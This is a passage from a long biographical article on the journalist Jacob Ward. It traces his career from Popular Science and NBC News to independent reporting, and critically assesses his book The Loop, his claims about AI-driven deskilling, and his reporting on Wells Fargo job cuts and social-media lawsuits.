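# Jacob Ward: from Popular Science and NBC News to independent reporting on AI

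## Magazines and television, 1997 to 2018

Jacob Ward (born 1974) is an American science and technology journalist who edited the magazine *Popular Science* and reported for Al Jazeera and NBC News. In 2022 he published *The Loop*, a book warning about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects human decision-making. His career matters to public debate about AI because he has spent it explaining technology to general audiences, and because his warnings rest less on computing than on behavioral science, the experimental study of how people actually decide and act, which draws on psychology, economics and neuroscience.

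Ward started in 1997 as a reporter at *The Industry Standard*, a magazine about the new internet economy. He then held several magazine jobs that had little to do with science. According to television trade reporter John Eggerton's article *Al Jazeera America Adds Science/Tech Editor*, Ward was managing editor of *ReadyMade*, and both *Men's Journal* and *Architecture* employed him as a senior editor.

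### Popular Science

Ward joined *Popular Science* as deputy editor in 2006 and became editor-in-chief in 2012. He succeeded Mark Jannot, who left the magazine's publisher, Bonnier, to oversee content at Reader's Digest, according to Adweek's *Mark Jannot Joins Reader's Digest as Chief Content Officer*. In his biography for the Modern CTO podcast episode *How AI Will Dissolve Our Brains Just Like Google Maps*, Ward says *Popular Science* was then the largest science and technology publication in the world. Bill Mickey put the magazine's ratebase, the circulation it guarantees to advertisers, at 1.3 million in *With Redesign, Popular Science Tweaks Its 140-Year-Old Formula*.

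Ward was editor-in-chief only briefly. When he left in November 2013, Adweek's *Jacob Ward Departs Popular Science for Al Jazeera America* described him as having held the post "since last year". Roush (2018) wrote in *NBC News hires Ward to cover tech* that Ward had been editor-in-chief for "several years", which is true only of his time on the staff.

The April 2013 issue shows the magazine's range. Popular Science (2013) ran a feature on a NASA scientist who claimed to be close to faster-than-light travel, questioning in the subtitle whether he was for real. The issue also had an article by Mary Roach on how pet-food chemists get dogs and cats to eat, and short explainers on honeybee society and a robotic chicken butcher. Ward's letter to readers that month was about how darkness works.

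Ward lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and managed two dozen editors and designers in Manhattan. He flew in every few weeks and otherwise relied on email, the phone and a makeshift video rig. For an early article on the problem, *Popular Science Is Building the Telepresent Robotic Boss of the Future*, the magazine asked an MIT engineer about projecting a life-size hologram of Ward into the office. The engineer thought the laws of physics allowed it but that the hardware of the time could produce an image only a few inches tall. Robots were the fallback, but Ward was not sure an office could "invent a whole new social language around these robots".

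Ward tried working through a remote-presence device and wrote about it in "I Am Robot Boss," for the November 2013 issue of *Popular Science*. The device is a screen, a camera and microphones on wheels, which a distant user steers from a laptop. Ward wanted to know whether colleagues could connect "both intellectually and emotionally" without sharing a building. The first outing went badly and ended when the battery died. He hit a box, then rolled into the cubicle of the articles editor, who laughed in terror and turned her monitor toward him to prove that she was working.

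Ward tested four devices:

- The VGo stood four feet tall. Ward is six foot seven, and people bent down to its small screen as they would to a toddler.
- The QB, from a company called Anybots, was taller and could steer around some obstacles, but poor sound and video made conversation a strain.
- A $149 rolling iPhone mount from Romotive was only a few inches high, and Ward decided against peering up at his staff from a conference table.
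- The Beam, from Suitable Technologies, had a large, clear screen at eye level, and Ward kept it.

Scott Hassan, who ran Suitable Technologies, had designed the Beam so that people would trust it. It could not record, so that colleagues would not censor themselves near it. It shut down when it lost Wi-Fi, so that it would not roll away with nobody in control. Hassan also left out the sensors that helped the VGo and the QB avoid obstacles, because he believed people would accept the machine only if a human was obviously and completely in charge.

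Ward concluded that a telepresence robot works once the people around it can forget it is there. If they have to lean in or speak up, he found, the conversation stays a novelty or becomes a nuisance. With the Beam he could look over a layout on a designer's wall, zoom in on cover sketches and take part in staff meetings without everyone talking at once. One editor asked to talk privately, spoke to him through the robot behind a closed door, and told him afterward that she had got used to it. The managing editor never got used to it. She recoiled whenever it approached and told people to get it away from her.

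This is thin evidence about remote work, because it comes from one office where employees were giving their boss their opinion of his robot. The length of the trial is also unclear. The editors advertised 120 days on the cover of Popular Science's November issue, *Fake Meat Is the Future of Our Planet*, but a month in its table of contents. The article is more useful as a record of what Ward was paying attention to. Most of it concerns eye level, embarrassment and trust, and it treats the hardware as a means to those ends. In 2013 he counted it a success when people stopped noticing the machine. In his later work on AI, he also focuses on what people do without noticing, but he is much less cheerful about it.

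Ward made the point more generally in "Technical Problems", his editor's letter in the same issue. He wrote that the world belongs to engineers, and that anyone who needs a spacesuit or a bridge should call one. But engineers had moved on to phones, software and video compression, so they were now "building social experiences", and the results could be awkward. His example was Eric Paulos, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, who in the mid-1990s built a small blimp that let a remote operator see and talk to people. Paulos told Ward that the work had drawn him away from robotics and toward social cues such as how long people hold a gaze. Ward saw the same problem in the issue's cover story on artificial meat, where engineers had to overcome people's disgust.

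A month earlier he had been more optimistic. In his letter in the October issue, Popular Science's *The Brilliant 10* (2013), he argued that cars shape American life so thoroughly that a change in one changes the other, and that electric and self-driving vehicles were about to bring such a change. He wrote that carmakers were "pretty much ready to go" with full autonomy, adding in parentheses that the lawyers felt differently. He also wrote that the magazine's most important function was "to spot the next corner early".

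In September 2013, during Ward's last months as editor, *Popular Science* stopped taking reader comments on its website. According to WBUR's *Popular Science Disables Online Comments* (2013), a University of Wisconsin study had found that rude comments skewed readers' views of an article, and the magazine's staff thought this especially harmful for science, where comments can suggest a dispute over matters that scientists regard as settled. The researchers' department, LSC (2013), confirmed that work on this "nasty effect" by Dominique Brossard, Dietram Scheufele and Ashley Anderson had informed the decision.

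Suzanne LaBarre, who ran the magazine's digital content, argued publicly for the change, and critics thought she had overstated the study's findings. Marie-Claire Shanahan of the University of Calgary told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that the civility of the comments had no significant direct effect on how readers saw nanotechnology, the subject of the test article. By her reading, 83 percent of the article's influence came from factors unrelated to the comments. The unqualified claim that rude comments skew what readers think went further than the result, but the staff's worry had some basis, because a study can find no direct effect and still find that rudeness sways particular groups of readers.

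Cliff Ransom, the executive editor, took over after a month's vacancy and introduced a redesign in February 2014. According to Mickey, work on the redesign had begun months before the handover, so it started under Ward. Ransom wanted more people in the stories, including social scientists, and put an Olympic ski racer on the cover, which had traditionally shown a futuristic device.

### Television

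Ward had worked in television for several years by then. He hosted *The Truth About Traffic* for the Discovery Channel in 2009, and in 2010 he was a correspondent on *NOVA ScienceNow*, the PBS science program hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. In 2012, the year he became editor-in-chief, he hosted two one-hour specials for the National Geographic Channel, *America's Money Vault* and *Top Secret*. In the trade press, Eggerton called Ward an "analyst" for the Discovery and National Geographic channels, while Roush credited him with hosting investigative documentaries for both channels and PBS.

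Al Jazeera America, a cable news channel that the Qatari network Al Jazeera launched in the United States in August 2013, hired Ward as its science and technology correspondent. David Doss, who ran its news programming, said in the hiring announcement that Ward "knows how to make complex topics understandable and exciting". When the American channel closed, Al Jazeera kept him on for its international service, Al Jazeera English. *Jacob Ward*, a profile from the Berggruen Institute, which later sponsored his fellowship at Stanford University, dates his time at the two channels from 2013 to 2018.

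Ward's beat was wider than his job title suggests. In his biography for Modern CTO, he describes it as where innovation meets national security and geopolitics, and lists the heroin epidemic, environmental threats and the effects of gun violence among the subjects he covered. He also says he found a new way of telling stories there, presenting dark material in an upbeat, high-energy way. Both the subjects and the style he describes differ from the magazine's, which usually covered new machines in a tone of delight.

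In a January 2026 episode of his podcast, *The Rip Current with Jacob Ward*, Ward recalled covering a robotics contest at a Florida speedway about a decade earlier. The contest was run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and he said the robots "failed spectacularly" at tasks such as opening doors and climbing stairs. He gave neither the year nor his employer, but the setting matches the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials of December 20 and 21, 2013, a few weeks after Al Jazeera America hired him.

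DARPA (2013) had built eight tasks at the Homestead speedway, south of Miami, to simulate the work a robot would do in a disaster zone while its operator stayed out of danger. Sixteen teams took part. The tasks sound trivial. DARPA's *DRC Trials 2013* (2013) mentions opening doors and walking a short distance. JPL, the NASA laboratory that entered an ape-like robot called RoboSimian, compared the robots' pace to a tortoise's. It described the climbing test as a ladder, whereas Ward remembers stairs. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the audience sighed when a gust of wind slammed shut a spring-loaded door that CHIMP, Carnegie Mellon University's robot, had carefully pushed open.

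Ward found the contest funny and a little sad, and it showed him how hard human behavior is to automate. DARPA, the organizer, was more positive. It announced "impressive demonstrations of robot skill" and made eight of the teams eligible for up to $1 million each to prepare for the finals. The two views can both be right, since a prototype may impress engineers and still be bad at everyday tasks such as opening a door. Ward brought up the contest again in 2026 because it no longer reflected what robots could do. He had just seen humanoid robots lifting, carrying and improvising at the CES trade show, and Hyundai was planning to have them in American factories by 2028.

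Toward the end of his years at Al Jazeera, Ward took on other projects. *Jacob Ward*, a ScienceWriters speaker profile for an October 2017 conference, mentions *Complicated*, a ten-episode Audible podcast about humanity's most difficult problems, and *Hacking Your Mind*, a public-television series on human decision-making, then in production. He began the Stanford fellowship in 2018 and joined NBC News that December.

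Some biographies also list CNN among Ward's employers. On his website, Ward says that he has been a correspondent for "Al Jazeera, CNN, PBS, and NBC News", and the publisher's profile, Hachette's *Jacob Ward*, gives the role as science and technology correspondent. Neither dates the CNN work, though Hachette's wording places it before or alongside the early part of his time at NBC. The 2017 conference profile and Roush's 2018 notice don't mention CNN, and neither does the year-by-year career history that Ward supplied to Modern CTO, which goes directly from Al Jazeera to NBC. A brief or freelance arrangement would fit all of these accounts, but none confirms one.

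## From the science of bias to a book about AI

Between 2016 and 2020 Ward co-wrote and hosted *Hacking Your Mind*, a four-hour PBS series on how people make decisions. Its main lesson was that the brain makes most choices quickly and without conscious deliberation. According to the blurb from the broadcaster GBH, people live much of their lives on "autopilot", and marketers and social media companies rely on this.

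Ward likes to explain this with the school run. He told Modern CTO that when he has to take his child to a doctor's appointment on a school morning, he inevitably drives to the school first, steering a heavy vehicle through traffic without noticing. When he went to England for the series, he had to drive on the left and think about every turn, which exhausted him.

He traces his interest in AI to this work. He told the podcaster Jordan Harbinger in June 2026 that about 15 years of research had taught him how rarely people make their own choices, and that he began thinking about AI because it is "the perfect technology for playing on these automatic systems". In The Creative Process' *How AI is Reshaping Reality, Creativity & Our Future*, he added that companies build interesting technologies, need to profit from them, and are tempted to aim them at people's oldest instincts.

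These recollections date from years afterward, but the book's changing description fits them. An early biography from Robotics Alley, written while Ward was at Al Jazeera, described a book about "the science of bias", due in 2018, and a television series due early that year. By the time of his Stanford fellowship, the notes to All Turtles' podcast episode *Tech journalist Jacob Ward* described a book about AI and behavioral science. In October 2019, when Ward gave a talk, *The Loop* (2019), at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, the book was subtitled "Decision Technology and How to Resist It" and due in 2020. PBS showed the series that year, according to the notes to Priess (2022), *The Chatter Podcast*, but Hachette did not publish Ward's *The Loop* (2022) until January 25, 2022, with a new subtitle that began "How Technology Is Creating a World Without Choices".

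The book on AI still seems to contain the book on bias. In Richland Library's chapter list, the early chapters have titles such as "Illusions" and "Two systems", and "What AI isn't" is the seventh of twelve.

Ward's fellowship ran from 2018 to 2019 at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), a Stanford center that hosts scholars and some writers for a year. He arrived with his subject, having already worked on bias for two years. The Berggruen Institute's profile says that he began writing *The Loop* at the center, which Ward credits with "space and companionship". He started the NBC job partway through the fellowship. He also discussed Silicon Valley's techno-utopianism on the center's podcast, *Human Centered* (2019), and the center co-sponsored the Long Now talk.

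During this period, Ward suggested to All Turtles that people's cognitive abilities are a finite natural resource, and that companies should answer for what they extract. This idea is more radical than most of those in the book's publicity.

### The argument of *The Loop*

*The Loop* opens with a generation ship, a spacecraft on a journey so long that only the distant descendants of its first passengers will arrive. Ward told Harbinger that the nearest habitable planet is about 200,000 years away, roughly as long as modern humans have existed. He wanted to cast doubt on billionaires' talk of leaving Earth and to make readers think about effects that take generations to appear. He calls one of these effects the loop, a cycle in which AI learns from people's automatic decisions, steers later ones, and so narrows the choices people make.

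The argument has five premises:

1. People make most of their decisions automatically.
2. Automatic decisions follow patterns, so an outsider can predict them.
3. Companies profit by training AI on those patterns and using it to steer people.
4. People hand over choices whenever they can, because deciding takes effort.
5. A system trained on past choices offers more of the same. People pick from what it offers, their picks become new training data, and over generations the range of choices shrinks.

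In his summary of *The Loop* for the Next Big Idea Club, Ward describes a fast-thinking brain, about 30 million years old, that makes people jump away from a snake, and a slow-thinking one, at most 100,000 years old, that invents law and art. He says people use the fast brain most of the time while believing they are using the slow one, and that under pressure the fast brain makes errors researchers can predict with formulas.

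Ward thinks AI is simpler than people assume. A system that separates dogs from cows finds whatever variables distinguish them, such as size, and has no other understanding of either animal. People see it get the answer right and mistake it for an expert. They then trust similar systems to decide who gets a job, a loan or bail, and eventually forget how to decide without them. According to AI and Faith's *Book Review of The Loop*, Ward calls the last step, in which predictions shape the behavior they are supposed to predict, "performativity".

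The book's clearest example is social casino games, gambling simulators that are free to start. Ward interviewed people addicted to them, and a *Washington Post* review reposted on NetGalley's page for *The Loop* describes players, often poor and at low points in their lives, who spent tens of thousands of real dollars on in-game currency. Ward argues that the company uses records of players' impulsive play to identify who is likely to keep paying. It then aims its software at these people, whom the industry calls whales, because they bring in the most money. The player stops deciding when to quit and takes the next offer. In Ward's account, each purchase gives the software more data, which makes the next offer harder to refuse and the player less likely to spend the time or money on something else.

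The example illustrates prediction and profit well, but it gives weaker support for the final step, because an addicted player's choices narrow over months or years, while the argument is about generations. People were also addicted to slot machines long before machine learning.

Predictive policing fits the end of the argument better. Ward rode with officers whose patrols followed PredPol, software that uses records of where crime happened before to forecast where it will happen next. Officers who patrol where the software predicts crime will find it there, and their reports can make the next forecast look right. Ward also worried that if a department planned its budget around a software subscription instead of overtime for detectives, a later police chief could inherit the software without the detectives and have fewer options.

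Ward doesn't want to abolish AI. One researcher told him that with an AI system and the country's birth certificates, he could find the apartments that need repainting to protect children from lead poisoning. Nobody makes money from removing lead paint, so the work goes undone. Ward concludes that nobody makes money selling to the slow-thinking brain either. That claim is odd in a summary meant to sell a serious book, since such books appeal to slow thinking. The weaker claim that selling to impulse is usually more profitable is enough for his argument.

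His main remedy is to keep some things inefficient on purpose. A federal judge told him that defendants could enter a plea by swiping left or right on a phone. Courts instead make them appear in person, and Ward thinks the inconvenience is useful because it makes them stop and think. He also points to lawsuits against casino-game makers and to the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines. That program keeps a socially necessary product viable while paying for the harm it does, and he suggests something similar for AI.

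### How much is automatic?

Ward told Harbinger that the central finding of a century of behavioral science is that people make only "a tiny fraction" of their decisions for themselves. This is hard to confirm because the fraction depends on what counts as a decision. Nearly all decisions are automatic if they include every turn of a steering wheel, but far fewer are if only choices like a school or a job count. The idea of two brains is also a simplification. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who popularized it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), called his two systems fictitious characters and warned readers not to look for either in a particular part of the brain.

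Ward's most dramatic evidence is an experiment by the neuroscientist Beatrice de Gelder. As he told it on Modern CTO, a stroke had blinded a man as if someone had "cut the optic nerve" with scissors. The researchers were getting nowhere, so on a whim over lunch they put obstacles in a hallway and asked him to walk down it without mentioning them. He went around every one, apparently without knowing it, since he answered "Do what?" when they asked how he had done it.

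The walk happened, but Ward gets the injury wrong. De Gelder and colleagues reported in *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008) that the patient, known as TN, had two strokes, which damaged the visual cortex first on one side of his brain and then on the other. Brain imaging showed that he had no functional visual cortex left. The strokes came 36 days apart, according to *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*, a later paper on TN.

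The difference matters because the optic nerve carries signals from the eye to the brain. If both of TN's optic nerves had been cut, no visual signals would have reached his brain and he would have walked into the wastebasket. Some signals from his eyes still reached parts of the brain other than the visual cortex, and could guide his movements even though he wasn't aware of seeing anything. Researchers call this blindsight. Harbinger guessed correctly during the interview that the nerve might be fine and the damage further along.

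De Gelder's own article, Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind*, does confirm Ward's account that TN avoided every obstacle without knowing that they were there or that he had done anything special. But the test was less of a whim than Ward suggests. According to Scientific American's *Blindsight*, the inspiration was an early 1970s experiment by Lawrence Weiskrantz and Nicholas Humphrey on a monkey with no primary visual cortex. Weiskrantz, who coined the word "blindsight", is the man walking behind TN in the video.

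The experiment is good evidence that the brain can use visual information without awareness, even for a task as complicated as navigating a cluttered corridor. It provides little evidence about how often healthy people do this, and none about how they choose a mortgage. Ward links the experiment to everyday life through a follow-up study, in which people with similar injuries unconsciously imitated the expressions on faces they could not see. He connects this to feeling like an emotional wreck after scrolling through TikTok, which may be right but is his own extrapolation.

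### Google Maps and skill loss

Ward usually sums up the book in one line: AI will do to people's ability to make good decisions what Google Maps did to their sense of direction. He compares judgment to a muscle that wastes away without use. In the Google Maps comparison, Ward claims both that navigation apps cause skill loss, the weakening of an ability that a person has handed over to a machine, and that AI will weaken judgment in the same way.

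There is some evidence for the first. Harbinger's show notes link to *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-Guided Navigation* (2020), in which Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot studied 50 regular drivers. They asked the drivers about their lifetime use of GPS and tested them in virtual environments where they had to find their own way. Heavier users had worse spatial memory. Among 13 drivers retested three years later, those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply. The heavy users did not think they had a worse sense of direction, which suggests that they weren't using GPS more to make up for a poor one. But the retested group was very small, and the researchers didn't assign anyone to use GPS or go without it, so the study can't establish the cause.

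The best-known study of skill loss with AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before it was introduced and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. The doctors were experienced specialists and the drop appeared within months, so the result is alarming if AI was the cause. But the study was observational, and a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

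A randomized experiment avoids that problem, but it measured whether people gained a new skill rather than whether they lost one they had. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterward, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it do the work. The experiment covered only a single session.

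These results make Ward's worry reasonable for particular skills that people practice and then stop practicing, but they don't show that judgment in general weakens without use. Choosing a partner has little in common with spotting an adenoma, and nobody has followed a group of people long enough to see whether handing many small choices to AI makes them worse at big ones.

Joel Beasley, who hosts Modern CTO, objected that letting Google Maps handle navigation might free the brain for other things. Ward agreed that it can. Making choices automatically once helped early humans in this way, he said, by freeing attention that they needed to stay alive and later used to wonder about the future. He argued that modern life doesn't apply the same pressure, so the brain saves effort without necessarily using it for anything else, and the result is "more loss than gain". Beasley then suggested that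 people who understand the danger can choose which skills to keep sharp. Ward agreed that some will, and expects them to be the winners. He was concerned about everyone else, and compared AI to cigarettes, which governments regulated because willpower was not enough for millions of smokers.

The second reply is better. Ward's claim that people waste the attention they save needs evidence, and he gave none. Plenty of people use the time a machine saves them for work or their children. But even if offloading is good on average, a product can harm the people least able to resist it, and the casino games show that a company may make most of its money from them.

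### Reviews and a new subtitle

Professional reviewers disagreed about the book. In *The New York Times*, Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had written her own critique of algorithms, called it "a fascinating survey of the known spectrum of human biases" and agreed with Ward that people should think twice before trusting AI. Hachette used that praise in its publicity. The longer extract on Book Marks' page for *The Loop* is more critical. O'Neil thought that Ward was "fighting an uphill battle" because most readers would not expect police algorithms to target them, and that some of his examples did not work.

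Gabriel Nicholas, in *The Washington Post*, was much harsher. He thought the book had "little new to offer" and was a sign that criticism of technology had hardened into a genre. In the extract collected by Book Marks, he complains that Ward had the right anecdotes for exploring AI's ethical ambiguity but used them to prove that AI is almost always bad. This is a little unfair, since Ward wanted AI to be used to find lead paint, though his argument about an ever-narrowing spiral leaves little room for such examples.

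A deep-learning engineer who reviewed the book on NetGalley found more specific problems. Ward writes that AI "is being refined entirely inside for-profit companies", but his next example is a university project with Pentagon funding. The engineer also thought Ward had misunderstood some basic terms, including the objective function, the quantity that a system learns to maximize. The most serious complaint about the narrowing was that recommendation systems can lead people with unusual tastes to artists they would never have found, and that a suggestion does not necessarily change what anyone likes. The engineer wanted figures, such as how many YouTube viewers search for something specific and how many let the next video play. Without such figures, the last premise is a plausible forecast with less support than the earlier ones.

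OpenAI released ChatGPT ten months after *The Loop* came out. For the paperback, which Hachette listed for October 3, 2023, the publisher changed "Technology" in the subtitle to "AI", making it *How AI Is Creating a World Without Choices and How to Fight Back*. It also changed the book's description of the loop from a process that left each generation with fewer choices to "a shrinking cycle of narrowed choices and lost skills".

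## Technology correspondent at NBC News, 2018 to 2024

NBC News hired Ward in October 2018 for its business and technology unit, and he started that December, based in San Francisco. According to Roush, he was to cover the tech industry "with an emphasis on technology's role in society". Ward also included human behavior in his description of the beat, in a biography he supplied to the Milken Institute for a 2024 conference. He reported for *NBC Nightly News*, *TODAY* and MSNBC. While at NBC he also lectured at the d.school, Stanford's design institute.

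He was still writing his book when he took the job. A profile from the Aspen Ideas Festival, apparently from the time of his Stanford fellowship, gives its title as *Black Box: AI, Bias, and the Fight to Amplify Humanity*. A black box is a system whose inner workings outsiders can't see, so this title stressed AI's opacity rather than its effect on people's choices. The subtitle was more hopeful than the later warning about "a world without choices". Ward's 2024 publicity biography was still partly hopeful, saying that AI would amplify "good and bad human instincts".

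Ward discussed *The Loop* on NBC's morning show, TODAY, on January 25, 2022, the day Hachette published the book. According to the summary accompanying the segment, *How artificial intelligence is taking over our decision making* (2022), he said that technology will take over decisions ranging from how people talk with friends to whom they hire. His biggest concern was "cynical and manipulative people" who use AI to find those most susceptible to addictive apps, such as gambling apps.

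This danger is simpler than the loop the book describes, and gambling apps are easier to explain in five minutes. The loop doesn't require anyone to be cynical. For example, the police officers who followed PredPol's forecasts weren't trying to manipulate anybody.

Even with gambling apps, it is hard to show in a short television report that AI made a player spend more, because some people would gamble heavily without it. A reporter can interview a player, check what they spent and ask the company how it chooses whom to target. But isolating the AI's effect would require comparing similar players who did and did not receive the targeted offers, and the company holds that data.

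Ward left NBC in 2024, according to Omidyar Network (2025), a philanthropic organization that later supported his reporting. His Milken Institute biography, for a panel on digital media and youth mental health, also describes the job as over and says he was working on a book about "the great ideas humanity should not pursue". Neither source gives a reason for his departure. He has since run his own outlet, The Rip Current. In June 2026, CNN (2026) announced that he had joined as an on-air contributor, which may be why his website lists CNN among his employers.

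## Independent reporting and proposals since 2024

The Rip Current is a newsletter and podcast about what Ward calls the "big, invisible forces" in modern life, from technology to greed and beauty. He publishes it on Substack about twice a week, with some of it reserved for paying subscribers, according to Reletter's *The Rip Current by Jacob Ward*. His guests between May and August 2025 included a Northern Ireland peace negotiator, a critic of cryptocurrency and a writer whose book covers the science of alcohol. Other guests were closer to the subject of *The Loop*, including Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University who argues for "cognitive liberty", a right to keep companies and governments from interfering with one's mind.

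Ward also comments on the week's news. In an April 2026 roundup, reposted in KHIT Blog's *Some random Rip Currents from Jacob Ward* (2026), he noted that Meta had announced a tool to record employees' keystrokes as AI training data, then announced 8,000 layoffs two days later. "The sequence is the story," he wrote. Two days is far too short for Meta to have trained replacements on the recordings, so the sequence can't show that the tool caused those layoffs, though it does give the remaining employees a reason to ask what the recordings are for.

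### Who pays for the work

On July 9, 2025, Omidyar Network named Ward one of six reporters in residence. The residency was to last six months and came with a monthly stipend of an undisclosed amount, travel expenses and access to the organization's contacts. Omidyar Network promised the reporters full editorial control. A podcast listing from January 30, 2026, in Ivy.fm's *Podcasts about rip currents* still described Ward as a resident, so he may have stayed longer than planned or his biography may have been out of date. By June, CNN described the residency as over.

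Omidyar Network wants digital technology to lead to "shared power", and it asked this group of reporters to focus on regulation, market concentration and the effects of technology on workers. Ward had already expressed similar views in *The Loop*, published three years before the residency, so the money probably affected which stories he had time for more than what he concluded. He mentions the residency in his biographies. In October 2025 Omidyar Network also opened a separate fund for single projects. Journalists who use that fund must credit it in their published work, but the announcement set no such rule for residents.

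Ward also advises "companies large and small" on deploying AI, according to a biography in Urgent Futures' *How AI Futures, Authoritarianism, & Behavioral Science Fit Together*. A reporter could be tempted to go easy on a client, or to exaggerate a danger that he is paid to help companies avoid. Ward discloses that he does this work, but the biography doesn't name the companies, so readers can't use it to check whether he reports on any of them. CNN's June 2026 announcement doesn't mention the advising, so it's unclear whether he still does it.

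None of these biographies gives a title or date for the book on ideas humanity should not pursue, and CNN mentioned only *The Loop*. Ward was still developing the theme around the start of 2026, when he told Modern CTO that he was writing about "a new proposed philosophy of restraint". "Great ideas we shouldn't pursue" is also among the topics in Singularity Weblog's *Jacob Ward on The Loop, AI, and a World Without Real Choices*.

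### AI and job cuts at Wells Fargo

In January 2026 Ward spent a week talking to Wells Fargo tellers for *Hard Reset*, a newsletter about technology, labor and power. They told him that branches had gone from three tellers to two and then one, while lines got longer. In his notes to the podcast episode about the investigation, Ward wrote that an app now did work that used to require human judgment, with AI "guiding and surveilling every interaction". He titled the episode "Wells Fargo Is Firing Thousands of Workers Because of AI" and wrote that the bank had cut 65,000 jobs since 2019.

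The number is about right. HRKatha (2025) reported that the bank had about 275,000 employees when Charlie Scharf became chief executive in 2019 and just over 210,000 by November 2025. But AI is a poor explanation for most of that decline. Scharf took over after a scandal in which employees had opened accounts without customers' permission, and regulators had capped the bank's assets. The bank left several lines of business and simplified its internal processes during those years, according to CeFPro Connect, and much of this happened before ChatGPT existed.

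The bank was also still working out where to use generative AI. Three days after Ward's episode, Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo Taps Amazon Web Services Executive to Expand AI Use* (2026) reported that the bank had hired Faraz Shafiq to study which of its needs the technology could meet. "Firing" is misleading too, since HRKatha reported that the bank preferred to shrink by not replacing people who left, though the last teller in a branch has to do the work either way.

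Ward's claim about future cuts is better supported. Reuters reporters Biswas and Nguyen (2025) wrote in *Wells Fargo planning more job cuts this month* that the bank was planning more cuts as part of an AI efficiency push. In May 2026 Scharf told investors that AI both is and isn't a threat to employment. He said the risk is that the losses and gains may not affect the same people or come at the same time, ESG Dive reported.

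Ward has a similar concern. He found that the cuts were hitting women without college degrees hardest, especially Black and brown women, for whom retail banking had been a dependable route into the middle class. On Modern CTO he cited Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, who worries that AI will hurt women without degrees the way offshoring hurt men without them. A bank can add as many software engineering jobs as it cuts teller jobs and still leave the tellers worse off.

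Ward presented the tellers' union drive as a response to these pressures. By then 28 branches in 14 states had voted to join the Communications Workers of America (CWA). But Fortune's *Wells Fargo employees in New Mexico jump on union gains* (2023) describes the first vote, in Albuquerque in December 2023, and the workers' complaints mostly predated AI. Labor Notes' *Wells Fargo Workers Push to Bring A Union to the Banking Industry* describes stagnant pay and a fear that the sales pressure behind the accounts scandal was returning. In a survey by the Committee for Better Banks, which supports the drive, 84 percent of branch workers said they worried about rising sales pressure. Understaffing was another common complaint, which AI could be making worse.

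The Wells Fargo union drive had already slowed when Ward reported on it, and branches then began leaving the union. Reuters reporter Daniel Wiessner found in *Wells Fargo workers nix another union as tide turns* that only four branches had held elections in 2025. By May 20, 2026, five of the 28 unionized branches had dropped the union, including one in Wilmington, Delaware, where workers had voted 5–0 to join in 2024. None of the 28 had a contract.

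The union blamed the bank for stalling negotiations and campaigning against it. Wells Fargo generally denied wrongdoing, and a legal group that helps workers leave unions said employees had decided they were better off on their own. Staff turnover is another possible explanation, because two or three departures can change the majority in a small branch. The first three branches where workers tried to leave the union each had fewer than ten non-managerial employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo Union Drive Suffers Setback as Branches Decertify* (2026), and at least two had seen turnover.

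*Hard Reset* has its own connection to organized labor through its publisher, The Worker Agency. Reletter's *Hard Reset*, a listing from March 2026, names the agency as publisher and Ward as one of three authors. The Irish Times' *The mask is off in tech* (2025) describes the agency as a firm that does public relations for campaign groups and unions, and includes workers organizing at Google's parent company, Alphabet, among its clients. Those workers organized through the CWA, the same union as the tellers. The Irish Times does not name the Wells Fargo drive as a client, and the connection is not evidence that the agency influenced Ward's report. The newsletter's list of authors shows the agency's role, but Ward's episode notes don't mention it, and a sentence there would have been useful to listeners.

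### Social media's "Big Tobacco moment"

On February 9, 2026, lawyers gave opening arguments in two trials that Ward thought could become social media's "Big Tobacco moment". In Los Angeles, a 19-year-old woman was suing YouTube and Meta, which owns Instagram. She said their products had caused her anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts from the age of 10. In New Mexico, the state's attorney general was suing Meta for failing to protect children from sexual exploitation.

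Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case tried to get around it by treating the platform as a product with a defective design. On this theory, the company is responsible for infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations because it built them, just as a carmaker is responsible for its brakes. The plaintiff still has to prove that the design contributed to the harm, which is difficult because these features wouldn't hurt anyone without content to show. The companies can argue that any harm came from the videos and posts, which would bring the claim back under Section 230.

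The tobacco comparison is strongest on what the companies knew. Ward stressed internal documents about the risks to children, and similar documents badly damaged the cigarette makers. The comparison is weaker on causation. Decades of research had tied smoking to lung cancer, while the evidence on social media and mental health is more mixed, and a teenager's anxiety can have many causes. Smokers who sued on their own also lost for decades. The cigarette companies agreed to their largest settlement, in 1998, only after the states sued to recover the cost of treating smokers.

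In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded the woman $6 million, and a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. The Los Angeles case is the better test of the design theory, because the New Mexico case was largely about exploitation and what Meta had told the public about safety. The Los Angeles case was also a bellwether, a trial meant to show how more than 1,500 similar lawsuits might go. The verdict doesn't bind the courts hearing those lawsuits, but it gives the companies a reason to settle.

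Ward sees the cases as about more than social media. He told Modern CTO that American law is good at recognizing death and financial loss but bad at recognizing that a company has manipulated someone's choices. He thinks lawsuits against technology companies are starting to change that. In *The Loop*, he made a similar argument for suing the makers of casino games.

### Four proposals

On Modern CTO, Beasley told Ward he was frustrated that Ward had no answers. Ward said he gets this criticism a lot, and he offered several answers.

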